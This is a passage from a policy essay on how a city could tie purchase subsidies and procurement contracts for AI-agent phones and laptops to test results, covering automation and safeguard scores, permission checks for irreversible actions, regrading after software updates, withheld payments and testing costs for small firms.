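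- The phone gets one attempt at each of a set of everyday tasks, and the clock stops while it waits for an answer. Its success rate is the automation score.
- In another 300 tasks, the phone reaches a payment, a deletion, a message to someone else or another step that is hard to reverse. It must not take any of these steps without permission. This is the safety floor.
- Ordinary users receive plans from the phone that contain deliberate mistakes, such as a train on the wrong day. The laboratory counts how many mistakes they notice before approving.
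- Users try to stop the phone halfway through a task and undo what it has done. The safeguard score combines this result with the number of mistakes users noticed.

The test with deliberate mistakes matters because a maker could meet the floor with a phone that asks about everything. Its users would soon approve requests without reading them, so they would miss the mistakes and the phone would get a low safeguard score.

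A phone that passes the floor would earn a discount of 200 yuan × min(*A*, *S*) / 100. With an automation score (*A*) of 90 and a safeguards score (*S*) of 40, the discount would be 80 yuan. If the maker raised *S* to 80 by improving its confirmation screen and adding a reliable undo function, the discount would be 160 yuan. On a million phones, customers would save another 80 million yuan, so the engineers who build the undo function would now help earn the subsidy.

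The city could pay buyers straight away and recover money from the maker if later checks found that the phones sold differed from those the maker submitted. Holding back a large share of the payment would make less sense, because officials never learn about many of the mistakes a phone makes.

### When to withdraw the grade

The grade should apply to a specific version of the software. Lenovo's tablets, for example, got an important update less than two months after their results came out. But retesting a phone after every small update would be wasteful, and delaying a security fix could put owners at risk.

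A practical rule would let makers release security fixes immediately and report them afterwards. Makers would have to repeat the 300 floor tasks before changing the AI model, the apps the phone can operate, what it remembers or when it asks for permission. The rule should also cover changes to a model in the cloud, which can alter a phone's behaviour without an update to the phone. The laboratory would buy phones from ordinary shops and repeat some of the tasks on them.

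If a phone made a payment or deleted something without permission after an update, the city would suspend the subsidy for new sales as soon as the laboratory had reproduced the fault. The maker could restore the earlier version or switch off the faulty function while it worked on a repair. If it had not fixed the problem within, say, 30 days, the phone would lose its grade and the maker would have to stop advertising that grade. Buyers would keep their discounts, since they could not have known about the fault. The British Act similarly protects drivers who couldn't reasonably have known that their car had lost its authorisation.

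### A public purchasing rule

A government that buys devices for its own staff has an advantage over a subsidy office because it can see what happens to the devices. It can require access to activity logs, ask staff to report mistakes and compare suppliers doing the same work. This gives it a better chance of detecting harm, which makes a holdback more useful.

Suppose a city needs 5,000 laptops with an AI agent that answers letters from residents. Under a rule that favoured the highest device grade, the city would pay for abilities the office may not want. The city should describe the job and limit the agent to finding records and drafting replies, with an official approving each letter before it goes out. Suppliers would have to meet a minimum safety standard based on the office's own tasks, including letters with private information that the agent should not disclose. The city could then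 choose among the qualifying suppliers by price and by how often their agents' drafts were right the first time.

The contract could let the city hold back 10% of the price for a year and pay it, with interest, if the error rate stayed below an agreed limit. Major updates would go to 100 laptops first. If the agent began sending letters without approval, the city would return to the old version and stop paying for the AI service until the supplier had fixed the problem. If officials hardly ever needed to correct the agent's replies on a topic such as library opening hours, based on a year of logs, the city could let the agent send those replies by itself.

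### Testing costs, small firms and delay

The 300 floor tasks would take a manageable 25 hours at five minutes each. The tests with ordinary users would cost more, since the laboratory has to recruit people and check what they noticed. If the whole set costs 500,000 yuan, a maker that sells a million phones pays half a yuan per phone, while one that sells 10,000 pays 50 yuan per phone, a quarter of the largest possible discount.

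Lowering the minimum requirement for small firms would be a bad solution because a wrong payment costs the phone's owner the same no matter who made the phone. The city could instead pay for a small firm's first test, or let models with the same software and controls share a result. Sharing results would also have saved Lenovo from testing dozens of similar laptops separately.

Delay matters more for robotaxis than for phones, because robotaxis may prevent injuries. A safety floor for robotaxis should therefore require them to be safer than the drivers they would replace, rather than as safe as possible. A regulator can let a small fleet operate while it collects the evidence.

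The size of the payment also matters. In the worked example, no maker would launch with a safety floor and a reward of only 100 million yuan, because capability and safeguards together cost 140 million. A government that adds a safety floor to a small subsidy may prevent unsafe launches without getting any safe ones. If it thinks the product is worth having, it should pay enough to cover the safeguards too.
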